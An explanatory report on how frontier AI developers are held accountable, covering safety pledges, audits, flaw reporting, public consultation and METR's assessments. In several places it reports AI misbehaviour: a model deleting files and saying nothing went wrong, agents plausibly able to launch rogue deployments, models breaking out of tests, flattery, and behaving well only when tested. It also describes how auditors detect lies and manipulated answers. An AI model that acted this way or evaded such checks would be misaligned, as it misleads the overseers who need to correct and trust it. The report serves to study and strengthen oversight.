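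The first and third reasons justify rewriting a rule, since a promise that nobody can check or keep is not worth much. They are weaker reasons for dropping the pause, because the pause was meant for exactly the case in which the company could not meet its own requirements. Anthropic's answer, which Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes, is that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics were not persuaded. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement with Nobel laureates among its signatories that accused Anthropic of trading on its reputation for safety while abandoning its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

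Developers sometimes delay or cancel models without having published a pledge to do so. Shortly after that statement, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and said no incident had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. In September OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Both decisions are evidence of caution, but where no rule requires a delay, outsiders can't accuse a company of breaking a promise if it decides differently next time.

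### Rules in dispute

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own frameworks. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project says this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

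OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff meant, but the company published the clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A similar presumption would suit safety frameworks, because the developer could have written the rule clearly and benefits if it is vague.

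The second dispute concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning them the framework's risk tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct or shut down a model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It also said the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements.

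In its text, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says that it publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches, and it lists loss of control among the risks it assesses. OpenAI therefore has a better defence for omitting a tier number than for publishing no assessment of that risk. California's attorney general could settle such questions, but in February the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

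### The problem of many hands

When a developer breaks a rule or causes harm, it can be hard to hold any one person responsible. The hospital's records might have survived if the training team had chosen different data, the testers had tried longer tasks, a manager had delayed the release, or the hospital's own technicians had restricted the model's access. In 1980, Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can single out one as responsible. Punishing only the company spares the individuals most at fault, but penalties for individuals may fall on people who could not have prevented the harm.

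Thompson thinks individuals escape responsibility too easily. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone else who would have done the same, and nobody would be responsible. AI companies use a similar excuse when they say rivals would build dangerous models anyway. That prediction matters when judging whether a pause would help, but a company is still responsible for what it builds.

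Thompson also recommends describing a failure narrowly. It may be easy to identify who approved the release after reading the test results, even if no one can establish who lost the hospital's records. Written warnings also help identify who was responsible. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from the New York Times, reports that two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of tests months before OpenAI's models broke out of one. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Thompson concedes that even with good records, an organisation can do more damage than its members together deserve blame for.

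The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. She returned to them as a co-author of Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which updates them for machine learning. In the hospital's case, the four barriers might look like this:

- many hands: the trainers, testers, managers and technicians all point to somebody else
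- bugs: the developer says that all software has faults and that this one was unavoidable
- the computer as scapegoat: the developer says that the AI decided to delete the files
- ownership without liability: the developer profits from the model, but its terms of service disclaim responsibility for damage

Machine learning worsens several obstacles to holding developers responsible. Companies often build on models that other companies trained, so many people may already have contributed to each component. Errors are also harder to blame on anyone. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. Some error may be unavoidable, but somebody still decided that 6% was low enough. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm back through the development process a difficult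 technical problem that people can solve.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, are more pessimistic. They argue that some arrangements of people, AI systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement itself changes. Their study had three stages:

1. They searched a database of academic papers, narrowed 472 results, followed citations to other work, and selected 15 papers to analyse.
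2. They reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project. Of these people, 13 had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one.
3. They sorted the obstacles into 20 themes in nine categories, wrote a diagnostic question for each theme, and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

They detected 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The agent presented itself as a human programmer, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week.

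The figure of 17 is less informative than it looks. Three of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, resembles a natural person, or can understand and learn from consequences. By the paper's own reasoning, the answers would be "no" for any current AI system. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case and that they relied on three public sources. More importantly, an AI system's inability to bear punishment matters only if nobody else can answer for the harm. A frontier developer can, because it is a company that courts can fine and its name is on the product.

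Two other findings apply more directly to developers. Twenty passages in the interviews, and none in the 15 papers, concerned professionals who were unaware of the standards that applied to them or had no contact with those standards. New professional standards will achieve little if the same is true of them. The researchers also describe "nominal responsibility", in which the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene. They found only six passages about it, but it is a real danger for companies that try to solve the problem of many hands by giving one person a title. For example, a head of safety who has to sign every release but cannot delay one can be blamed for harm they had no authority to prevent.

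### Checks inside the company

Thompson's remedy is to appoint named overseers before anything goes wrong and make them responsible for finding and correcting flaws in the organisation. If they neglect that duty, it is clear who is to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the people who know an organisation best often have friends there.

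Banks and many other large companies divide this work into three layers. An AI developer could do the same:

1. A named manager owns each risk. One manager, for example, has to make sure that a new model does not delete files against instructions.
2. A separate risk team checks the manager's work and can challenge it.
3. Internal auditors check both and report directly to the board.

OpenAI's framework makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's code of practice. That identifies the company to sue, but not the person responsible for assessing a model for loss of control.

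Gaps like this are a natural subject for internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' compliance with their own frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly tested particular models and safeguards. The paper compares what internal auditors could examine instead:

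| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities and the reliability of safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| System | Security, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or override a release | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | How the levels work together | Slowly | High | Medium |

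Governance audits are the obvious place to start when checking whether a company follows its own rules. They are inexpensive, and an auditor who read the Preparedness Framework before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex might have noticed its ambiguous wording. But a governance audit could confirm that every manager had signed the right form and miss that the tests behind the forms were poor, so auditors also need to examine some of the technical evidence.

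The company also has to decide who the auditors are, how often they work and what they can see. Its own employees can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. Frequent audits take up staff time, but an annual audit may come too late. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. Auditors who can read test logs and interview staff will learn more than those who see only policies. The company can limit the security risk by letting them view sensitive files only in a controlled room.

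These are proposals based on auditing standards and earlier research, and the paper did not test them inside an AI company. Internal auditors also depend on the board, which may ignore an unwelcome report. The EU's code requires its signatories to assign someone to assess how they manage serious risks, but lets them choose who. Employees can provide another check. Anthropic's updated policy for reporting breaches of its framework, published in March 2026, lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

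### A disaster that breaks no rule

A hypothetical developer has a framework that covers the same four risks as OpenAI's: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It tests a new model for all four, finds nothing alarming, publishes the results on time and releases the model. An ambulance service then uses the model to dispatch its crews. During a heatwave, the model confuses streets with similar names, and 40 people die waiting for help. No professional standard required the developer to test for this, and the death toll is below the threshold in California's law, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

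The developer did well on responsibility, even though the outcome was terrible. Judging responsibility separately from the outcome helps show whether the rules need to be enforced or improved. The developer may still have failed on other dimensions. People who needed an ambulance did not get one, and their families might win damages for negligence. A finding of negligence would mean that the developer had broken a legal duty after all.

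Whether a developer deserves blame depends partly on who made the rules weak. If legislators passed a narrow law, they share the blame. If the developer wrote its own narrow framework, "we followed our policy" is a poor excuse, because it means only that the developer did what it had chosen to do. The excuse is worse if the company has fought stricter laws. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had said the law required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

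Weak rules also distort comparisons between companies. A developer that promises almost nothing can have a perfect record and look better than one with fifty demanding commitments, which will probably break a few. For example, Anthropic had to admit that its tests were three days late only because it had set itself a deadline.

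## Responsiveness: does the developer meet the needs of those it affects?

Responsiveness covers people's needs as well as the demands they express. The developer had kept every rule, but that made no difference to the people who called for an ambulance during the heatwave and needed it to arrive.

The callers needed the developer to test its model on streets with similar names, though nobody had asked it to. Demands, such as faster answers, lower prices or fewer refusals, are easier to count than needs, which require somebody to judge what is good for another person. A company that claims to know its customers' needs better than they do can use that claim to justify almost anything.

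### A chatbot that flatters its users

Suppose a man shows a chatbot a business plan that would use up his savings. One version points out that the plan has no customers, and another calls it brilliant. He rates the second version higher and comes back the next day. If the company trains its next model on such ratings, the model will learn to flatter people. The company will look responsive if it counts ratings, but much less responsive if it asks the man a year later what happened to his savings.

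In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and the new version praised almost anything. Users who tried it before the release seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update but withdrew it within days, after other users complained about the flattery. That August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users asked for it back, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. This gave those customers what they wanted, but whether it met their needs depends on how many of them relied on the model in ways that harmed them, which the requests could not show.

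Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, its models are to discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company plans to test 15 behaviours, including support for people's autonomy, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how to measure human well-being. Asking users a month later whether a chatbot's advice had helped them would be a crude measure, but probably better than a rating given while the chatbot was praising them.

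### People who never use the product

In November 2025, 38% of US adults said they never used AI in their personal lives, down from 51% in April, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The share has probably fallen further since. These people can't use a product's rating buttons to give feedback, though AI can still affect their jobs, loan applications and safety.

People who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it can also have interests that conflict with those of its users. If a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for fifty fake reviews of a competitor and it writes them, it satisfies the owner but harms the competitor. A developer that learns only from its users' ratings would count this as a success.

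Companies also hear more from some outsiders than from others. Stewart (2017), in *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, argues that global regulators systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organised economic interests. AI developers probably have a similar bias, since a large customer can telephone an executive, unlike a person who lost a job to that customer's software.

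### Is responsiveness part of accountability?

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg (2009) argues in *Accountability* that responsiveness may result from accountability but is not part of it. He considers an organisation accountable if somebody has the right to make it explain and justify its decisions, and to penalise it if it refuses. Unlike Bovens, he does not require that anyone be able to penalise it for the decisions themselves.

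Lindberg argues that only someone with discretion can be accountable. A puppet has nothing to answer for because it makes no decisions, and the same would be true of an organisation that did exactly what people told it. Accountability and responsiveness can even conflict. Judges must apply the law regardless of what politicians or voters want, so courts are, in Lindberg's words, accountable for being "non-responsive". He also describes powerful patrons who give their followers protection and favours. The followers may get much of what they want, but if they have no right to ask what the patron is doing or why, he is not accountable to them.

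Koppell includes responsiveness because some scholars use "accountable" in that sense. Members of the public seem to use the word that way too. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Report Reveals How an Overreliance on Accountability Data* describes research in which Americans saw reaching someone who listens to them as a fundamental part of accountability.

Lindberg's first two arguments apply only if responsiveness means meeting people's demands rather than their needs. A judge who ignores an angry crowd may be serving the public's need for impartial courts, and a developer that refuses to flatter its users may be serving their needs too. The patron is a harder case for Koppell, because he could meet all his followers' needs without answering to anyone. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o was similar. Users got what they wanted, but they could not have made the company explain the removal or stopped it from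 removing the model again.

So a developer can be responsive without being accountable. But people can still demand an account of how responsive it is, and Koppell's list would miss a common complaint if it left responsiveness out. When a developer makes a concession, it is useful to ask whether the people who benefited could have insisted on it.

### Complaints and reports of flaws

Some channels let people challenge a developer's decisions about them. Anthropic, for example, lets people appeal account bans and publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals. But the company judges these appeals itself, and the process does not help a restaurant that receives fifty fake reviews and may not have an account.

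Other channels collect reports of faults in the models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers they spoke to did not know about the developers' channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had 7 to 53 fields.

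Suppose a technician at the hospital traces the lost records to the model. In the comparison, Anthropic's and Google's forms were for reporting vulnerabilities, a term security specialists mostly use for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. A fault that makes a model delete files without any attacker might not clearly fit any of these forms. If the technician suspected competing models had the same fault, she would have to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

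Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws that is meant to solve some of these problems. It has six required fields and lets people send one report to several developers and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their comparison of how organisations collect reports also doesn't measure how many flaws those organisations fix.

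Public complaints can work faster than forms, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But they work best for faults that many people notice and find annoying or funny. A fault that affects one hospital may never attract that much attention.

### Public input on the rules for models

Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States:

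1. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.
2. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec.
3. Researchers and an automated system looked for disagreements between the two rankings and proposed changes to the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

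Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure may overstate public support for the rules, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so other researchers can check some of its conclusions.

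The exercise identified demands better than needs. Participants judged each answer without weighing competing concerns, such as whether people might become emotionally reliant on the model. Reading their explanations closely helped a little. A researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system had missed.

OpenAI also kept the final decision. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected their views, and it was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

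Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 it added a principle from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models, telling them to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The change was small, but outsiders can trace it from the public's votes to a product.

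Microsoft opened its draft code to six weeks of public comment on 14 September 2026. It had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft's questions included whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that the company plans to publish what it learned and a revised code by the end of the year. Microsoft expects to use the revised code to guide its models from 2027.

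Comparing the two versions will show what Microsoft changed, but not whether the comments caused the changes. To show that, Microsoft would have to publish the comments and its replies. Microsoft has no duty to respond to comments on its code, whereas US federal agencies generally have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't.

### Can an opinion poll create a duty?

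People join a consultation by choice or because a company picks them, but a poll can represent everyone, including people who never use AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Other pollsters found similar shares earlier in the year, with 63% saying "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026).

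The poll question did not cover what any company should do, so it is limited evidence that developers have a duty to slow down, even though the public bears the risks and most people object to the pace. AP-NORC's questions about priorities concerned the government, and about eight in ten adults wanted it to keep AI under human control. People may also want things that are hard to combine. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans wanted to slow AI development, but most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China.

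There is also a problem of principle, because if companies had to slow down when a poll favored it, they could have to speed up after a later poll, even if the risks had not changed. Lindberg warns that officials who have to please the public may do what is popular instead of what is right. A poll of Americans also leaves out people in other countries, who bear the risks too.

The polls weaken a defence developers might offer, that the public has tacitly accepted the risks of AI because so many people use it, since most adults say development is going too fast. If those who impose large risks without consent owe an account, the polls strengthen the case that developers owe one. They don't establish what the pace should be, but they give developers a reason to explain why the current pace is acceptable, preferably to a legislature or regulator that can reject the explanation.

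### What could be measured

Companies can easily count consultations, participants and comments, but these figures show only that people had a chance to speak. BTW Media's *Accountability metrics that count meetings instead of corrections* makes this criticism of ICANN and proposes counting corrections and the time they take. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly think that the number of decisions a company changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of times it stopped a system. Four measures would suit AI developers:

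| Measure | What to count | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported flaws fixed | Fixes as a share of all confirmed flaws | Declare difficult reports out of scope |
| Time to fix | Days from the report to the fix, including flaws still open | Leave out the open ones |
| Changes due to outside input | Rules or decisions changed after a challenge, with the challenge identified | Claim credit for changes it had already planned |
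| Redress | Payments and other remedies for people the model harmed | Include rewards to researchers who find bugs |

The second measure is especially easy to distort. Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports on the same day, fixes 50 easy flaws in two days each and leaves the other 50 open for a year. It could truthfully report an average repair time of two days. If it included the open flaws, the average would be at least 183 days:

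(50 × 2 + 50 × 365) ÷ 100 = 183.5

Developers publish parts of this information. Anthropic's figures on reversed bans are a narrow example of the third measure, and its disability principle and the changes OpenAI adopted after its 2025 exercise are other examples. OpenAI's bug bounty page has shown how many security flaws the company paid rewards for and the average payment, but the money goes to the people who found the flaws, not to anyone harmed by them. Compensation from lawsuits often stays secret because the parties settle. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of flaws developers fix or how long the fixes take unless developers publish the reports they receive, so they have to rely on whatever totals a company releases.

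All four measures also depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it to a model. The families of the people who died waiting for an ambulance might never learn that an AI system had confused the streets. The deaths would not appear in any of the figures unless the ambulance service reported the fault or the developer looked for it.

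## What audits examine and how much they can establish

Nobody had tested the ambulance service's model on streets with similar names, so the fault went unnoticed until people had died. An outside auditor might have found it earlier, but only if they had tested that kind of task and counted a confused address as a failure. What an audit can establish depends on its object (what the auditor examines), its criterion (what the auditor compares it with) and its evidence.

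### Object, criterion and evidence

An auditor could have examined the developer of the hospital's file-deleting model in any of these ways:

| Object | Question | Possible criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How often does it delete files that users want to keep? | The error rate the developer published | Repeated test runs |
| Product | Does the version the hospital bought ask before deleting anything? | Product safety law | Tests with the hospital's settings and tools |
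| Security | Could an intruder steal the model or tamper with it? | An information security standard | Attempted break-ins, access logs |
| Company governance | Did the person who approved the release see the test results? | The developer's safety framework | Decision records, staff interviews |

An audit's result can depend on the criterion used. A model that deletes files in 4% of long tasks could pass an audit against a framework that covers only weapons and cyberattacks but fail one against product safety law. A company's own claims are a weak criterion if they are modest, because a claim such as "the model may make mistakes" is easy to verify.

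Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. That excludes internal auditors and the two indices that grade AI companies mainly on their disclosures. They say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet, so two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different verdicts.

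An auditor can be right about the object and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

- The company runs many models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one.
- The company changes the product after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe separately, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps as an agent.
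- The company protects its public product well but leaves the servers that store its models exposed.

Some researchers conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained chip use may reveal an undisclosed model. However, a wider audit either takes longer or leaves less time for each model.

### Four levels of assurance

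Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors assume | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | The company's statements are true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any concealment |
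| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
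| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also inspections of hardware and facilities at short notice | No evasion method exists that expert designers failed to foresee | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

A higher assurance level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, not that the company is safer. For example, an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

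The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 would have mattered to the hospital. Suppose the developer ran ten tests of file handling and published the best three. At AAL-1, an auditor would probably take the developer's word that these were typical. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the internal tests and read the logs, and would have a good chance of noticing the other seven.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible with the tools available in January 2026. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors have to establish that nothing is missing from the records, which is much harder than checking the records they receive. For example, if a company says that a tenth of its chips sat idle last month, auditors need a reliable way to rule out a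 secret training run on them, and tracking computing power that closely is still technically hard.

Auditors would also need to inspect models thoroughly without being able to leak them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a system for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident records, destructive tests of sample chips and several independent audit teams. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty. They guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

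The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though it calls these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles than price. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

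### What METR has examined

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents, and sorted the evidence as a detective might:

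1. Means: what harmful things could the agents do?
2. Motive: might they try to do them?
3. Opportunity: would the companies' safeguards stop them?

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

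This assessment was wider than a typical AAL-1 audit because it covered companies instead of single models, but it lasted only a month and METR depended heavily on what the companies provided. Under the terms, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot rule out that another company joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. The four companies in the report could redact facts about themselves but could not veto the report.

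METR has since reviewed two parts of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The three assessments show how much "independent review" can vary even when the reviewer is the same:

| Assessment | What METR could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could withdraw or redact its own information, but not veto the report |
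| Review on misalignment, October | Only Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| Review on AI research, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively light. Reviewers who read only a company's own report can find bad reasoning in it, but they are unlikely to find facts the company left out.

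The November review came out of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

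That partial disagreement is a good sign, because an auditor who always agrees with the company adds little. But readers cannot fully check the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged the redactions, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI on a narrower task, assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not lead models to attempt it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims are better to audit than the general claim that a model is safe, because a single well-documented attempt would refute the one about internal use. OpenAI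 signed similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose that a model deletes the wrong file once in every 10,000 tasks, at random, and an auditor gives it 1,000 tasks. Each task has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so the auditor's chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

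1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The auditor would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor would need n runs, where 0.9999^n = 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A fault this rare may still be serious. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it would delete the wrong file about 1,000 times a day.

The same reasoning limits what a clean result can establish. After 1,000 runs without a fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. That upper limit is 30 times the true rate in this example.

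Auditors can detect failures much more easily if they know where to look. The hospital's model deleted files in 4% of long tasks, so an auditor who ran only long tasks would need 74 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. But the model reported that nothing had gone wrong, so the auditor would also have to check the files instead of relying on the model's summary.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that behaves well only when it does so could pass all 30,000 runs. More runs of the same kind would not solve this problem, but examining the model's internals might.

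### Three simulated audits

How much does a look inside help? Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits to find out. A small neural network, called a probe, did the auditor's job, after learning it from examples with known answers. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

- Access was the amount of the audited model's internal activity that the probe received. At the lowest setting it received only the model's answer. Higher settings added a numerical score or word probabilities, and then hidden layers, the stages of computation between the input and the output.
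- Data was the number of queries to the model.
- Compute was the size of the probe.

They trained and tested the probe 64 times for every combination.

| Audit | Models audited | Queries | Most useful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, plus data up to about 100 queries |
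| Detecting lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer, plus data |

**Fairness.** A classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. Its fairness gap here is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. If it gives one group an average score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access is unsurprising, because an auditor who collects enough of the model's answers can estimate the gap from those alone.

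**Manipulation.** A dishonest developer might intercept an auditor's query and return the model's answer to a different query, perhaps to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe detected this using AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

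A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries it had. On average, access to the model's numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The probe therefore needed more than the predictions, but even with all this access it scored only about 0.69, averaged over all amounts of data and compute. Matching internal activity across several layers is harder to fake than a single answer.

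The language models labeled statements true or false, sometimes after an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model labeled the same statement correctly at other times. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could replace some of this access, but not all. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe averaged 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

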